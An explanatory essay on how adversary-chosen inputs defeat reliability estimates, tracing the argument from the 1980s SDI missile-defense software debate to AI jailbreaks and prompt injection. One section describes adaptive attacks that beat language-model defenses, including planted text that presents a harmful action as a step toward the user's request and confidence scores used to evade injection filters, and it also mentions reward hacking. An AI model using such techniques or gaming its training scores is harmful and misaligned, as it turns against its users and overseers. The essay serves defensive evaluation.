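# Inputs Chosen by an Adversary: From Soviet Countermeasures to Jailbreaks and Optimizing AI Systems

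## Random faults, chosen inputs and opponents who adapt

An adversary-chosen input is one that an opponent has found or built to make a system fail. The system may be a missile defense, an image classifier, a chatbot, or an AI agent that reads email and runs programs for someone. Its builders have usually tested it and can state how often it failed in those tests. Critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program of the 1980s, argued that this failure rate is of little use once an intelligent enemy picks the inputs. Computer scientists now make the same argument about machine learning, and some extend it to cases where the AI system itself seeks out weaknesses in the checks placed on it.

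Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses "Murphy's computer" to mean a machine on which a program has to work despite random errors and mistakes. Security engineers have to program "Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and his fellow security researcher Roger Needham for a machine on which somebody causes the errors deliberately. Statisticians have good methods for Murphy's computer. How much of that work carries over to Satan's computer?

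### What a reliability figure measures

A system's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive. For a program that controls an industrial process, the space might contain every combination of sensor readings and control settings. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, picture a fault as a subset of this space, and the system fails when an input falls inside the subset. This subset, the failure region, has both a size and a shape. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, report that failure regions are more often solid blocks or long strips than scattered points, so the neighbors of a failing input tend to fail too.

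A failure region does harm in ordinary use only as often as ordinary use lands in it. Reliability engineers therefore weight each input by how frequently it turns up:

average-case risk = Σ P(x) · L(x), summed over all inputs x

Here P(x) is the probability of input x in normal operation, and L(x) is the loss when the system handles it. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the sum is the probability that the system fails on the next demand. A tester can estimate this probability by drawing a few thousand typical inputs and counting the failures.

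Anyone worried about an opponent needs a different quantity:

worst-case risk = max L(x), taken over all allowed inputs x

The formula no longer includes P, so there is no reason to expect a sample of typical inputs to help. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) compare the two quantities for machine learning in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and point out that a model with a low average loss can do arbitrarily badly on any single input. Finding the maximum by brute force would mean trying every input. Researchers usually settle for a local version, in which they start from an ordinary input, look for the most damaging small change to it, and average the result over many starting points. Even this is too hard to compute exactly, so they run an attack and record how much damage it did. The true figure is at least that bad, so a weak attack can only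 err in the system's favor, whereas a random sample can err in either direction.

An old study of IBM software illustrates how far apart the two risks can be. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes how Adams examined nine large products and found that about a third of the observed faults were so rare that ordinary use would trigger each one roughly once in 5,000 years. On a simple additive model, removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. A vendor with limited staff should therefore fix the five-year fault and ignore the other hundred.

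That is sound advice for Murphy's computer, but an attacker who knows of a 5,000-year fault can trigger it at will. If the fault does anything an attacker wants (many don't), the vendor has left a hundred openings in order to close one. Zhao holds that a claim about reliability cannot replace a separate argument about security.

### One failing input in a billion

Suppose that a system takes an input of 30 bits and fails on exactly one of the 2³⁰ possibilities, which is one in 1,073,741,824. A tester runs a million inputs chosen at random. The chance of hitting the bad one is

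1 − (1 − 1/2³⁰)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00093

or about 0.09 percent. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make the same point with round numbers. The tester will almost certainly see a million passes and report that the system hardly ever fails. If all inputs are equally common in use, the report will be correct. The average-case risk is about one in a billion, and the worst-case risk is 1.

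An adversary who wants the system to fail has little advantage over the tester if the system reveals only whether it failed. The adversary can avoid repeating guesses, but each wrong guess rules out only one of about a billion candidates. A million guesses have about a 0.09 percent chance of finding the failure, and the search takes some 537 million tries on average, or 17 years at one try a second.

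If the system also reveals after each try how many of the 30 bits match the failing input, the searcher can find that input one bit at a time. Suppose the searcher starts with all zeros and 13 bits match. Flipping the first bit changes the count to 14 or 12. The searcher keeps the flip if the count rose, undoes it if the count fell, and then does the same for each remaining bit. Each flip settles one bit and so halves the number of candidates. With the opening try, the search takes at most 31 tries, or about half a minute at the same pace.

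The failure region and the motive are the same in both cases. The second searcher's procedure was simple enough for a child to follow, and its power came from the feedback. An attacker's ability to observe results therefore matters as much as the attacker's intelligence.

Real systems seldom show so clearly how close they are to failing. They do leak partial signals, such as an error message, a delay or a confidence score, but whether those signals help an attacker has to be checked case by case. The toy example also leaves out prior knowledge and detection. An attacker who has the program's source code might find the bad input by reading it and need only one try. A defender might notice thirty strange requests in a row and block any more.

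All this makes the worst-case figure, taken alone, too harsh. Almost any large program has some input that breaks it, so its worst-case risk is as bad as can be, and the formula contains nothing about the cost of finding that input. Littlewood and colleagues proposed to measure the cost directly. Time is the wrong yardstick for security, they argued, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They put the attacker's effort in its place, counting money, hours, skill and even practice on some other copy of the system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the function

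R(e) = P(E > e)

the probability that it is still standing after an attacker has spent e. Count effort in tries, and the 30-bit system with yes-or-no replies has R(1,000,000) of about 99.9 percent. With the count of matching bits, R(31) is zero.

The numbers are hard to get for a real system. Reliability estimates depend on a fixed operational profile, meaning a stable distribution of inputs in use, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has one. Attackers abandon approaches that have failed, learn from each other, and invent attacks that nobody had anticipated. But the researchers then questioned their own contrast between accidents and attacks. They observed that an inventive attack and a strange accident look alike to the system's owner, because both involve an input the owner had not thought of. They even allowed that nature might be more surprising than an attacker.

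This objection has force for the first surprise but is weaker for the second and third. An attacker who finds a failure region tends to return to it, while accidents have no such tendency. Littlewood and colleagues themselves noted that some weaknesses allow many more breaches after the first with little extra effort.

### Saying who the attacker is

If security depends on an attacker's knowledge and resources, a claim of security has to state both. Security researchers call this statement a threat model, and it also covers what the attacker wants and can reach. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The claim is trivially false if it covers attackers who can rewrite the program, because no defense survives that.

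An attacker's goal against a malware filter is to get a harmful program labeled harmless; the opposite mistake may interest no one. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none, with gray-box attacks in between. Access is separate from knowledge. An attacker might control part of the filter's training data, alter the files it inspects, or only submit files and read the verdicts. The attacker's budget covers the number of submissions, computing time and money.

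Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A secret design generally doesn't qualify because it is hard to replace.

The meaning of an attack success rate, the share of attempts or target tasks on which an attack works, also depends on the threat model. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of robots and other machines that learn, warns against comparing these rates across different threat models or goals. A 5 percent success rate for an attacker allowed ten queries may be more worrying than a 50 percent rate for one with full access to the model's internals.

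### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Even with a proper threat model, a defender can test badly by relying on a static test, which runs the defense against a fixed list of known attacks. Those attacks were developed against older defenses, so a new defense may stop all of them merely because it is different. Like the million random inputs, they were chosen without regard to where this system's failure region lies. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defense being tested.

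In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models, adapting their attacks to each defense. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and in a prompt injection, instructions planted in a document or web page make the model act against its user. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded on more than 90 percent of target tasks against most of the defenses.

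One of the 12, called Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, succeeded against this defense in as few as 1 percent of test cases. An automated search that kept revising its planted text raised the success rate above 95 percent. A typical successful text presented the harmful action as a required step towards the user's own request. Repeating the request did not prevent this, because the model was still trying to fulfil it.

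The search also received feedback when it attacked four filters that screen text for planted instructions. After each attempt, it got the filter's confidence score, which is roughly like the count of matching bits. It beat three of the filters on more than 90 percent of target tasks and the fourth on 71 percent. The experiment doesn't isolate how much the score contributed, and human attackers also got through in the setting that gave them the least feedback. People have prior knowledge of what tends to fool a model, which can make up for limited feedback.

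Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. Their percentages therefore don't predict how often a casual attacker would succeed, and they grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated attempts. But a defender who wants to claim more than that needs to test the defense against attackers who adapt to it. *Towards Safe World Models (2026)*, a review of the safety of models that predict their surroundings, applies this rule strictly: a study that tries one fixed disturbance on one fixed defense cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defense.

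Resistance to an adversary is better evidence of resistance to random faults than the reverse. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a strong and determined adversary cannot make a system fail, that is good evidence that random bad luck won't either.

### Who does the searching

In the missile defense debate, the searcher is a rival state. It has laboratories, a strong motive and possibly years to prepare, but its feedback is poor. It cannot test its missiles against the other side's actual defense, so it has to rely on intelligence reports and trials against its own imitation of the system.

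When the target is an AI model, the searcher is a person or a program that a person started, and can often send thousands of queries cheaply and read every reply.

The AI system can also do the searching itself. In trial-and-error training, the designers supply the feedback by having each attempt scored, and the system shifts towards whatever scored well. If a trick they never intended earns a high score, training can find and reinforce it over many attempts. This is known as reward hacking, and it doesn't require malice.

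The evidence differs for each searcher, and so does what it can establish. Analysis before a system's first use can identify inputs that the design cannot handle, but it rarely shows how much effort it would take to find them. The wartime record of missile defenses involves real opponents with real budgets, but few engagements. A theorem covers every input if its assumptions hold, but NIST notes that widely used machine learning methods lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on. A successful attack in a laboratory or by a red team (people authorized to try to break a system) proves that failing inputs exist and shows how much effort was enough to find them, while a failed attack shows only that this attack did not work at that budget. Training experiments can show that a system will exploit a loophole in a setting that the experimenters built. Incidents show that this behavior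 also occurs outside such settings, but not at what rate, because nobody counts the times an agent encountered a similar loophole and did not exploit it.

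## The argument against missile defense software in the 1980s

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". This led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI. Its engineers hoped to shoot down Soviet ballistic missiles with rockets based on the ground and in orbit, and later perhaps with lasers. The Defense Department ran the program through a new office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO).

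According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study ordered by Congress, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield over the whole country, though many people thought it had. It proposed to build the defense in three phases. The first would only make Soviet planners less sure of what an attack could achieve, and the third would remove the threat of ballistic missiles altogether. Doubts about the software that would rule out the third phase may therefore be tolerable in the first.

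Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, wrote that the battle management software would have to recognize an attack, work out the path and likely target of each missile, tell warheads from decoys, decide which weapon should fire at what, guide the weapon there and judge whether it had hit. People would set the system's alert level. Once a battle began, computers would do nearly everything else, because no team of officers could track hundreds of thousands of objects for half an hour.

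### How an attacker could defeat the defense

An intercontinental missile needs 25 to 30 minutes to reach its target. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, explained why the first few minutes mattered most to a defense. While the booster rocket is burning, the missile is large and fragile, its flame is visible from a great distance, and all its warheads are still in one place. A carrier called the bus then releases the warheads one at a time. They coast through space for most of the flight and re-enter the atmosphere above their targets.

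An attacker can respond to weapons that strike missiles during the boost phase by shortening that phase. The American MX missile, then under development, was to burn for 180 seconds and finish at an altitude of 200 kilometers. Bethe and colleagues described a hypothetical version with a faster booster, which would finish in 50 seconds at 90 kilometers and weigh slightly less. The defender would have less than a third as much time to detect the missile, aim and fire.

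Decoys are the main problem in space. With no air to slow it down, a balloon keeps pace with a warhead while both are above the atmosphere. A single bus could release as many as 100 balloons of aluminized plastic weighing 100 grams each, or ten kilograms in all. The attacker would put the real warheads inside identical balloons, so the decoys would not need to look like warheads. A defender might tell warheads from decoys by disturbing the cloud, perhaps with a nuclear explosion, but the attacker could design the warheads to release more balloons afterwards.

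The attacker can also saturate the defense by sending more of everything. The Soviet SS-18 was limited by treaty to ten warheads but could carry 30 or more smaller ones. Faster boosters would make saturation harder to stop. Suppose that 10,000 warheads meet three layers of defense and that each layer stops 90 percent of what reaches it. Ten warheads get through. If faster boosters cut the first layer's success rate to 50 percent and the other layers work as before, 50 get through. But the other layers would probably do worse, because they would face five times as many warheads and more decoys. Bethe and colleagues expected the attack to overwhelm the layer in space unless the boost-phase weapons had greatly reduced it first.

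The Soviet Union could also attack the defense's satellites. The Office of Technology Assessment worried most about nuclear weapons launched from the ground directly at a satellite. Their explosions do damage over such a distance that they need only rough aim, so jamming their sensors achieves little. The Soviet Union had deployed fast, nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow more than 15 years earlier and could probably adapt that technology. SDIO replied that a combination of shielding, maneuver, satellite decoys and return fire could keep enough of the system working.

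Decoys can also undermine "adaptive preferential defense", a tactic SDIO planned to use, in which the computers work out where the warheads are heading and first protect the targets that the fewest warheads are approaching. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example with 2,000 warheads, 1,000 interceptors that never miss, and 1,000 targets, of which half face one warhead each and half face three. Interceptors assigned at random save about 312 targets. The adaptive tactic saves 666, because it uses one interceptor for each of the 500 lightly attacked targets and the other 500 interceptors to cover 166 more. If every warhead comes with nine decoys that the sensors can't tell from it, each lightly attacked target seems to face ten warheads, so the interceptors cover only 100 targets and the attacker destroys the other 900. This happens even though the program calculates correctly,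 because the attacker prepared its inputs.

American scientists had made the countermeasure argument long before SDI existed. In March 1968 Garwin and Bethe published an article in *Scientific American* on the missile defenses then under consideration. Bethe and colleagues later summarized the scientists' technical and strategic arguments from those years. The proposed systems were vulnerable to deception and to an early attack on their exposed radars, and the Soviet Union could in any case add enough missiles to get through. They credited these arguments with leading to the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defenses. The United States still deployed missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which designers had originally conceived as the ideal countermeasure to such defenses.

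Bethe also expected opponents to design around whatever the United States built. China had no intercontinental missile force at the time, but its engineers would know the outline of American plans. In Time's *The ABM*, an article on that earlier debate, Bethe predicted that the American system would probably determine how China deployed its missiles. This is an adaptive attack in which each move takes years.

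Supporters of SDI answered that countermeasures cost money and might not work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published the fullest version of this reply in *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*. It argues that the Soviet Union could attack the defense, protect its missiles or build more of them, but that each course was expensive or risky, and none would leave the Kremlin confident that its forces could do their job. The foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* adds that computers, sensors and launches into orbit were getting cheaper, while ballistic missiles, a mature technology, benefited much less.

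This is a fair reply, because it is easy to conclude that a defense is useless once a countermeasure exists, without asking what the countermeasure costs. SDIO had itself accepted such a test. Under the Nitze criteria, a defense had to be easier to maintain than to defeat. Whether a defense passes probably depends on the countermeasure. Ten kilograms of balloons must cost very little compared with the missile that carries them, whereas new boosters for some 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles would cost a great deal.

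Neither side had good measurements. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that very little SDI money had gone into designing, building and testing decoys and similar devices, although the system's effectiveness depended on them. OTA also tried repeatedly to find an adequate analysis of space mines, which are satellites that trail another satellite and explode on command, and concluded that neither SDIO nor its contractors had done one. SDIO did have an assistant director for countermeasures, Keith Taggart, who took part in OTA's workshop on Soviet responses in January 1987. His title doesn't show that SDIO ran red teams against its own designs, and the spending suggests that it did little, if any, work on building and testing attacks.

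The Office of Technology Assessment delivered its classified report in August 1987, then revised it with staff from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization until both considered it fit to publish. The Defense Department cleared everything except the three chapters on countermeasures. The published volume contains only their tables of contents and a summary of their conclusions, so outsiders could not check the analysis behind them. The Office of Technology Assessment complained that withholding the chapters kept nothing from potential adversaries that they did not already know, and stifled debate at home.

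In 1983, a government team of experts concluded that space-based defense was feasible even against sophisticated Soviet countermeasures, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival*. But in its volume on battle management, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, the team predicted that developing the software would be far more complex and difficult than any civil or military software project yet completed.

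### Which difficulties come from the opponent

David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from SDIO's panel on computing for battle management on June 28, 1985, and sent eight short essays with his letter. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that SDIO had asked nine scientists to serve on the panel at $1,000 a day. Parnas was not the first to raise the software problem in public. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, has collected his writings from the period, including a June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* that he believes was the first in a popular publication to explain it. But supporters could not easily dismiss Parnas as an opponent of weapons, because he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had no general objection to defense research.

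Parnas began with a difference between software and the products of older branches of engineering. An amplifier behaves continuously, meaning that a small change in its input causes a small change in its output. An engineer who keeps its parts within their normal range can use mathematics to rule out surprises. A program can handle one value correctly and fail completely on the next, so a successful test is weaker evidence about nearby inputs. But this is true of all software, including the software people rely on, so Parnas still had to explain what was special about SDI.

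He listed six characteristics of the battle management software, and the opponent is responsible for roughly half of the trouble.

The software would have to recognize warheads and decoys whose characteristics no American could know for certain before the battle. Programmers need assumptions about targets to decide how often to sample the sensors, how to filter out noise and what counts as a match. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" if the Soviet Union changed its missiles on the day of the battle.

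Missile defense software would run on a network of computers, sensors and weapons. The attacker might already have destroyed some of these and might be jamming the links between the rest, so programmers could not know which parts of the system their program would have to work with.

The software would also have to meet strict deadlines without a known workload. Programmers often handle deadlines by calculating the heaviest possible load in advance and scheduling around it. The load on missile defense software would depend on how many targets the Soviet Union sent and what kind they were. American programmers could not list these inputs in advance, and Parnas doubted that anyone could predict even the worst case.

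The other characteristics would be just as troublesome if no adversary were choosing the system's inputs. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. A war of about an hour would leave no time to find and fix bugs. The program would be much larger than any before it and would have to work with sensors and weapons that had large programs of their own, which other people would keep modifying.

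Testing belongs partly in both groups. The United States could test the defense against its own missiles and decoys, but not against the ones Soviet engineers were reserving for an actual attack.

Parnas doubted that a mathematical proof could take the place of a test. He had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. A larger budget might in time have raised that number, but it could not have met his other objection. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody had a specification for SDI that they could trust. He was equally doubtful about artificial intelligence, which at the time often meant programming a computer with rules of thumb from human experts. Parnas asked whether any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

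### Graceful failure and repair in use

An imperfect defense might still be worth having if it lost a little performance when something broke. Engineers call such software "fail-soft". Parnas had seen it succeed only under four conditions:

1. Engineers can predict the likely failures from past experience.
2. Failures of components are unlikely and statistically independent.
3. The system has spare capacity.
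4. The program can miss a deadline without lasting harm.

He held that battle management met none of them. An attacker can deliberately remove the independence of failures. If four communication links are each down 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all four will be down together one time in 100 million. That figure doesn't apply if an attacker jams all four at once. An attacker who suspects that the system has spare capacity can also add decoys until it runs out.

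Measures that protect against failure can also cause it. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an early attempt to launch the space shuttle, which carried four computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. Twenty minutes before lift-off, the fifth could not synchronize with the others. NASA postponed the flight for a day, but the operators of a missile defense would not have time to do the same.

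Parnas thought that programmers do not get large programs right at the first attempt. They release them, wait for complaints and make corrections. He described programmers who flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix code, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. "It is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable," he wrote. Companies that offer AI models to the public can at least repair them between attacks, but SDI's programmers could not do the same because there would be only one battle.

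The history of SAFEGUARD, the American missile defense of the 1970s, supports this claim. Its designers had taken great care to make the software tolerate faults, but tests of a prototype showed that they had prepared for the wrong ones. They corrected this within a few weeks by changing perhaps a tenth of the program. They could do this because they had planned for changes and because nobody was attacking them.

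The best engineering reply to Parnas came from the Eastport Study Group, which reported to SDIO's director in 1985. The group accepted that software of this size would contain errors and considered ways to make its parts less dependent on one another. If the computers managing different parts of the battle do not exchange tracking data while the enemy's boosters are burning, each program is easier to write and the loss of a link does less damage. The group estimated that this would require about 20 percent more interceptors in orbit, which seems worthwhile if the alternative is a system that nobody can understand.

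The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had released the analysis behind the 20 percent figure. It agreed that less coordination would simplify the overall design, but thought that each computer might have to track more objects and sort warheads from decoys by itself. It granted that SDIO's first phase would suit this approach fairly well, because the orbiting weapons would be so far apart that two would seldom have the same missile in range.

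Decentralization helps with size and broken links but does little against decoys. A hundred satellites running the same recognition program will all make the same mistake about a decoy balloon. In Parnas's terms, their failures are not independent, even if the satellites never exchange a message.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He sometimes went further and said that even with unlimited resources he could not build the system. His six characteristics support only the first claim. They explain why nobody could get good evidence that the software worked, but it might still work without that evidence.

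### The comparison with the telephone network

Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice president at AT&T Bell Laboratories and a former chairman of the Defense Science Board, told a Senate hearing that comparable systems on the ground had already demonstrated most, if not all, of what SDI's battle management required. He said the most relevant was the American public telephone network, whose software ran a huge, widely scattered system and kept calls going through when major circuits failed.

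The Office of Technology Assessment tested the comparison by listing seven traits that large, dependable systems tend to have and asking whether SDI, SAFEGUARD and the telephone network had them. Parnas sat on the agency's advisory panel, as did executives from the defense contractors Hughes and McDonnell Douglas, and SDIO's chief scientist attended as an observer.

| Trait | Telephone network | SAFEGUARD | SDI |
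|---|---|---|---|
| Long and rough use | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that designers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Familiar earlier systems to build on | Yes | Yes | No |
| A simple design | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| A disciplined development process | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Two of SDI's entries are unknown because no detailed design existed yet. The entries are judgments rather than measurements, and the agency did not claim that a system lacking one of these traits must fail. Its examples show that people can trust software before its first real use. NASA's programs for determining a satellite's orientation ran to between 50,000 and 125,000 lines, took about 18 months to write and had to work when needed. Engineers trusted them because each one was a modest revision of an earlier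 program. But these programs relied on sensors that observed the sky, and no adversary was manipulating what the sensors observed.

Like a defense under attack, the telephone network had adversaries, but people who cheated it to get free calls needed it to keep running. The designers also controlled much of the network's environment, including the signals that telephones sent, and they could measure traffic and check it against mathematical models. When a new switching system misbehaved, they could put the old one back. Even so, a group of engineers who designed and maintained switching systems at Bell Laboratories wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first went into the network. They estimated that about one error per thousand lines of code remained after rigorous testing, which weakens the argument that the network proved SDI would work the first time.

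The Office of Technology Assessment listed eight features that together distinguish military software from commercial software. Most are familiar engineering difficulties, such as size, long life and the need to respond in real time. The last is that military programs face "intelligent adversaries who actively seek ways to defeat them".

The enemy's choice of inputs undermines the statistical methods that might otherwise have rescued the case for SDI. The agency described how a tester can run a program on randomly selected inputs and internal states and conclude, for instance, that the chance of an unacceptable flaw is below one in 1,000. It said the tester has to know the set of possible inputs and be able to recognize a catastrophic result. For missile defense, that means knowing what the enemy will launch and which countermeasures it will use. Without this knowledge, the figure applies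 only to the inputs the testers thought of, and Soviet engineers would be working on others. Littlewood and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for a stable profile of use on which to base a measure of security.

SDIO relied heavily on simulation. Of the $276 million that it had spent or would soon commit on battle management by June 1987, about 28 percent was for simulated battles and the technology to run them, compared with about 1 percent for research on fault tolerance. Simulations can reveal many errors, and repeated failure in them would have been a strong reason not to deploy. Success would have been harder to interpret, because engineers normally validate a simulation by comparing its predictions with events, and no one had ever observed a mass missile launch among nuclear explosions. The simulated enemy would also use only the tactics that its programmers had given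 it.

The Soviet Union could even degrade the software without firing anything. Large programs tolerate a limited amount of change, because each correction can introduce new errors, and eventually the changes add more errors than they remove. A new Soviet countermeasure would force a change in the American software, and the revised program would have to pass its tests again. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviets would partly control how often this happened. A steady supply of new decoys, or credible rumors of them, could keep the system from ever reaching the quiet period that it needed to pass a realistic test. (The rumors are an extension of the agency's argument, but a programmer who has to prepare for every plausible threat would find them nearly as disruptive.)

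The Navy had already done this kind of damage by changing its own requirements. It ordered combat software for a new class of destroyers whose equipment would only listen for enemy signals. A year into the work it added active electronic warfare, and a year later it removed that requirement. On the first ship's maiden voyage, the commander reported that software faults kept the ship from doing its job. The agency thought the changes were a prime cause of the faults, though probably not the only one.

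SDIO also replied that these standards would rule out weapons the country already relied on. The Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defense system had both entered service without a complete test. The Office of Technology Assessment itself acknowledged that both superpowers based their security on nuclear missile forces that had never operated in a war.

The reply shows that governments accept untested systems, so it would be inconsistent to condemn SDI for that alone. It is weaker evidence that the software would work. A Minuteman missile flies a course its owners chose, and few of its inputs come from the enemy when there is no defense against it. AEGIS is the better comparison because it has to deal with an enemy's choices. But the agency pointed out that AEGIS had operated only in simulations and tests, so its success was still partly unknown.

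The evidence from computing gave little support to the argument that software testing would improve rapidly, as the program assumed lasers and sensors would. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who observed that computer performance for a given price had improved a millionfold in 30 years and that no similar improvement was in sight for software. New ideas in software engineering typically took 18 years to move from research into common use. *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation* (Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1989) was still identifying the technology needed to test the system's software effectively and recommending research to develop it.

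### Uncertainty on both sides

Supporters' strongest argument for an imperfect defense was that if Americans could not know whether it would work, Soviet planners could not know either. A Soviet general planning a first strike would have one attempt, against a defense he had never been able to practice on. He might have an excellent decoy but could not find that out beforehand. SDIO could exploit this doubt even with an unreliable defense, as long as a cautious general would not risk his country on defeating it. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that such doubt might deter an attack.

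It also gave reasons to discount the benefit. Soviet planners already had to allow for missiles that might not work, and the threat of nuclear retaliation might be enough to deter them. The United States could complicate an attack more cheaply by making its own missiles mobile. A Soviet missile defense would create the same uncertainty about American retaliation.

Bethe and colleagues foresaw a different response from planners who did not know how good a defense was. The planners would assume that it might be good and build enough extra missiles to be sure of getting through, so their uncertainty could enlarge the attack that the defense had to stop. Building more missiles also requires little feedback, because another thousand warheads are useful against almost any defense, even one the attacker understands poorly.

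The two sides might not remain equally uncertain. In a footnote, the Office of Technology Assessment mentioned that the Soviet Union might have high confidence in a secret countermeasure, such as a bug that a saboteur had planted in the American software. American leaders would then wrongly believe that the Soviet Union was still in doubt.

The agency went a step beyond Parnas on the likelihood of failure. It judged that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure in the first real battle, which it defined as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance. A system meant to destroy 10,000 warheads, for example, would destroy 1,000 at most. By "significant" the agency meant large enough to take seriously, and it gave no number. It could hardly have given one, since it was extrapolating from telephone exchanges, aircraft and warships to a kind of battle that had never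 happened. The Soviet Union might also have picked a countermeasure that the software happened to handle well. Analysts working on paper could identify the inputs that worried people and explain why tests would miss others, but they could not determine how the program would respond to them.

Reagan's original goal was to rely on a shield instead of the threat of retaliation. A country that does this has to know beforehand that the shield works, and no test available to SDIO could have shown that. The first phase was much less ambitious. The United States would have kept its missiles and its threat of retaliation, and the Office of Technology Assessment allowed that the risk of a software failure might then seem acceptable, because a first-phase system would have had little effect on the strategic balance.

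## What happened when missile defenses met real opponents

The United States never deployed SDI, so nobody learned how its software would have behaved in a battle. But its critics had also predicted that Soviet engineers would look for ways around the defense once they had a rough idea of it, and Soviet archives show how far that search went. Two later wars showed how Patriot, an American system that fires interceptors from the ground, performed against ballistic missiles. Patriot has a much smaller job than SDI's, which is to protect a city or a base against shorter-range missiles.

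### Soviet plans against SDI

In December 1985, Soviet scientists and officials told reporters how their country would respond to SDI, the American missile defense program. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*, they mentioned mines in orbit, coatings to deflect lasers, and larger numbers of more accurate missiles. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov denied that the Soviet Union would try to match SDI.

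Five months earlier, the Soviet government had approved research into such a system. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry, to describe the decision. Soviet designers were to have the technology for a multilayered defense, partly in space, by 1995 in case the leadership decided to build one. Many of the projects already existed, and the ministries probably bundled them to secure their funding. One spacecraft, a mock-up of an orbiting laser weapon called Skif-DM, launched in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error in its guidance system.

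By then Soviet leaders were turning to countermeasures. In October 1986, two days after a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on them, and in July 1987 the ministries presented two programs. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") was meant to get missiles past the defense. Its engineers planned boosters with shorter burn times, heat-absorbing coatings, and missiles that rotated in flight to reduce heating from a laser. For later in the flight, they planned new decoys and warheads that could maneuver or glide. They also studied a version of the SS-18 with eight second stages instead of one, so that the defense would face eight targets early in the boost phase. The Soviets estimated that this would reduce the payload only slightly and make the missile much more likely to get through. The other program, Kontseptsiya-R, covered ways to attack the defense's satellites.

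The list is close to the one that Bethe and colleagues had published in 1984. This confirms less than it seems to, because Podvig notes that most of these ideas were already in wide discussion, and Velikhov's group of scientists worked closely with American ones. Some Soviet planners may simply have read the critics. (That would be little comfort to a defender. An opponent who takes the idea for a decoy from an American magazine still has the decoy.)

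American intelligence saw no sign of new weapons yet. In the CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987), completed that November, analysts wrote that they knew of no major procurement program begun in response to SDI. They expected the Soviet Union to make its main choices between 1988 and 1990, and they estimated what some of those choices would cost:

| Response | Example | Cost in billions of 1982 rubles |
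|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm the defense | Ten years of extra production of three intercontinental missiles | 73 |
| Go around it | 320 bombers, their tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 |
| Shoot at its satellites | 1,200 interceptors and their radars | 25 |
| Mine its orbits | About 60 space mines | 6 |
| Build a Soviet defense | 3,200 ground-based interceptors and their radars | 50 |

The CIA's analysts did not judge whether any of these would work. They thought Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer understated the difficulty of anything beyond a limited response. Podvig, who had the Soviet documents, found that most of the planned measures were relatively inexpensive. The two findings are compatible because the CIA estimated the cost of whole fleets of additional weapons, while much of Protivodeystviye consisted of improvements that the Soviet Union could make to its missiles when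 it next replaced them, in about the mid-1990s. The attacker chooses the response, so the expensive ones matter little if a cheap one works, although the Heritage Foundation had argued that every Soviet response was expensive or risky.

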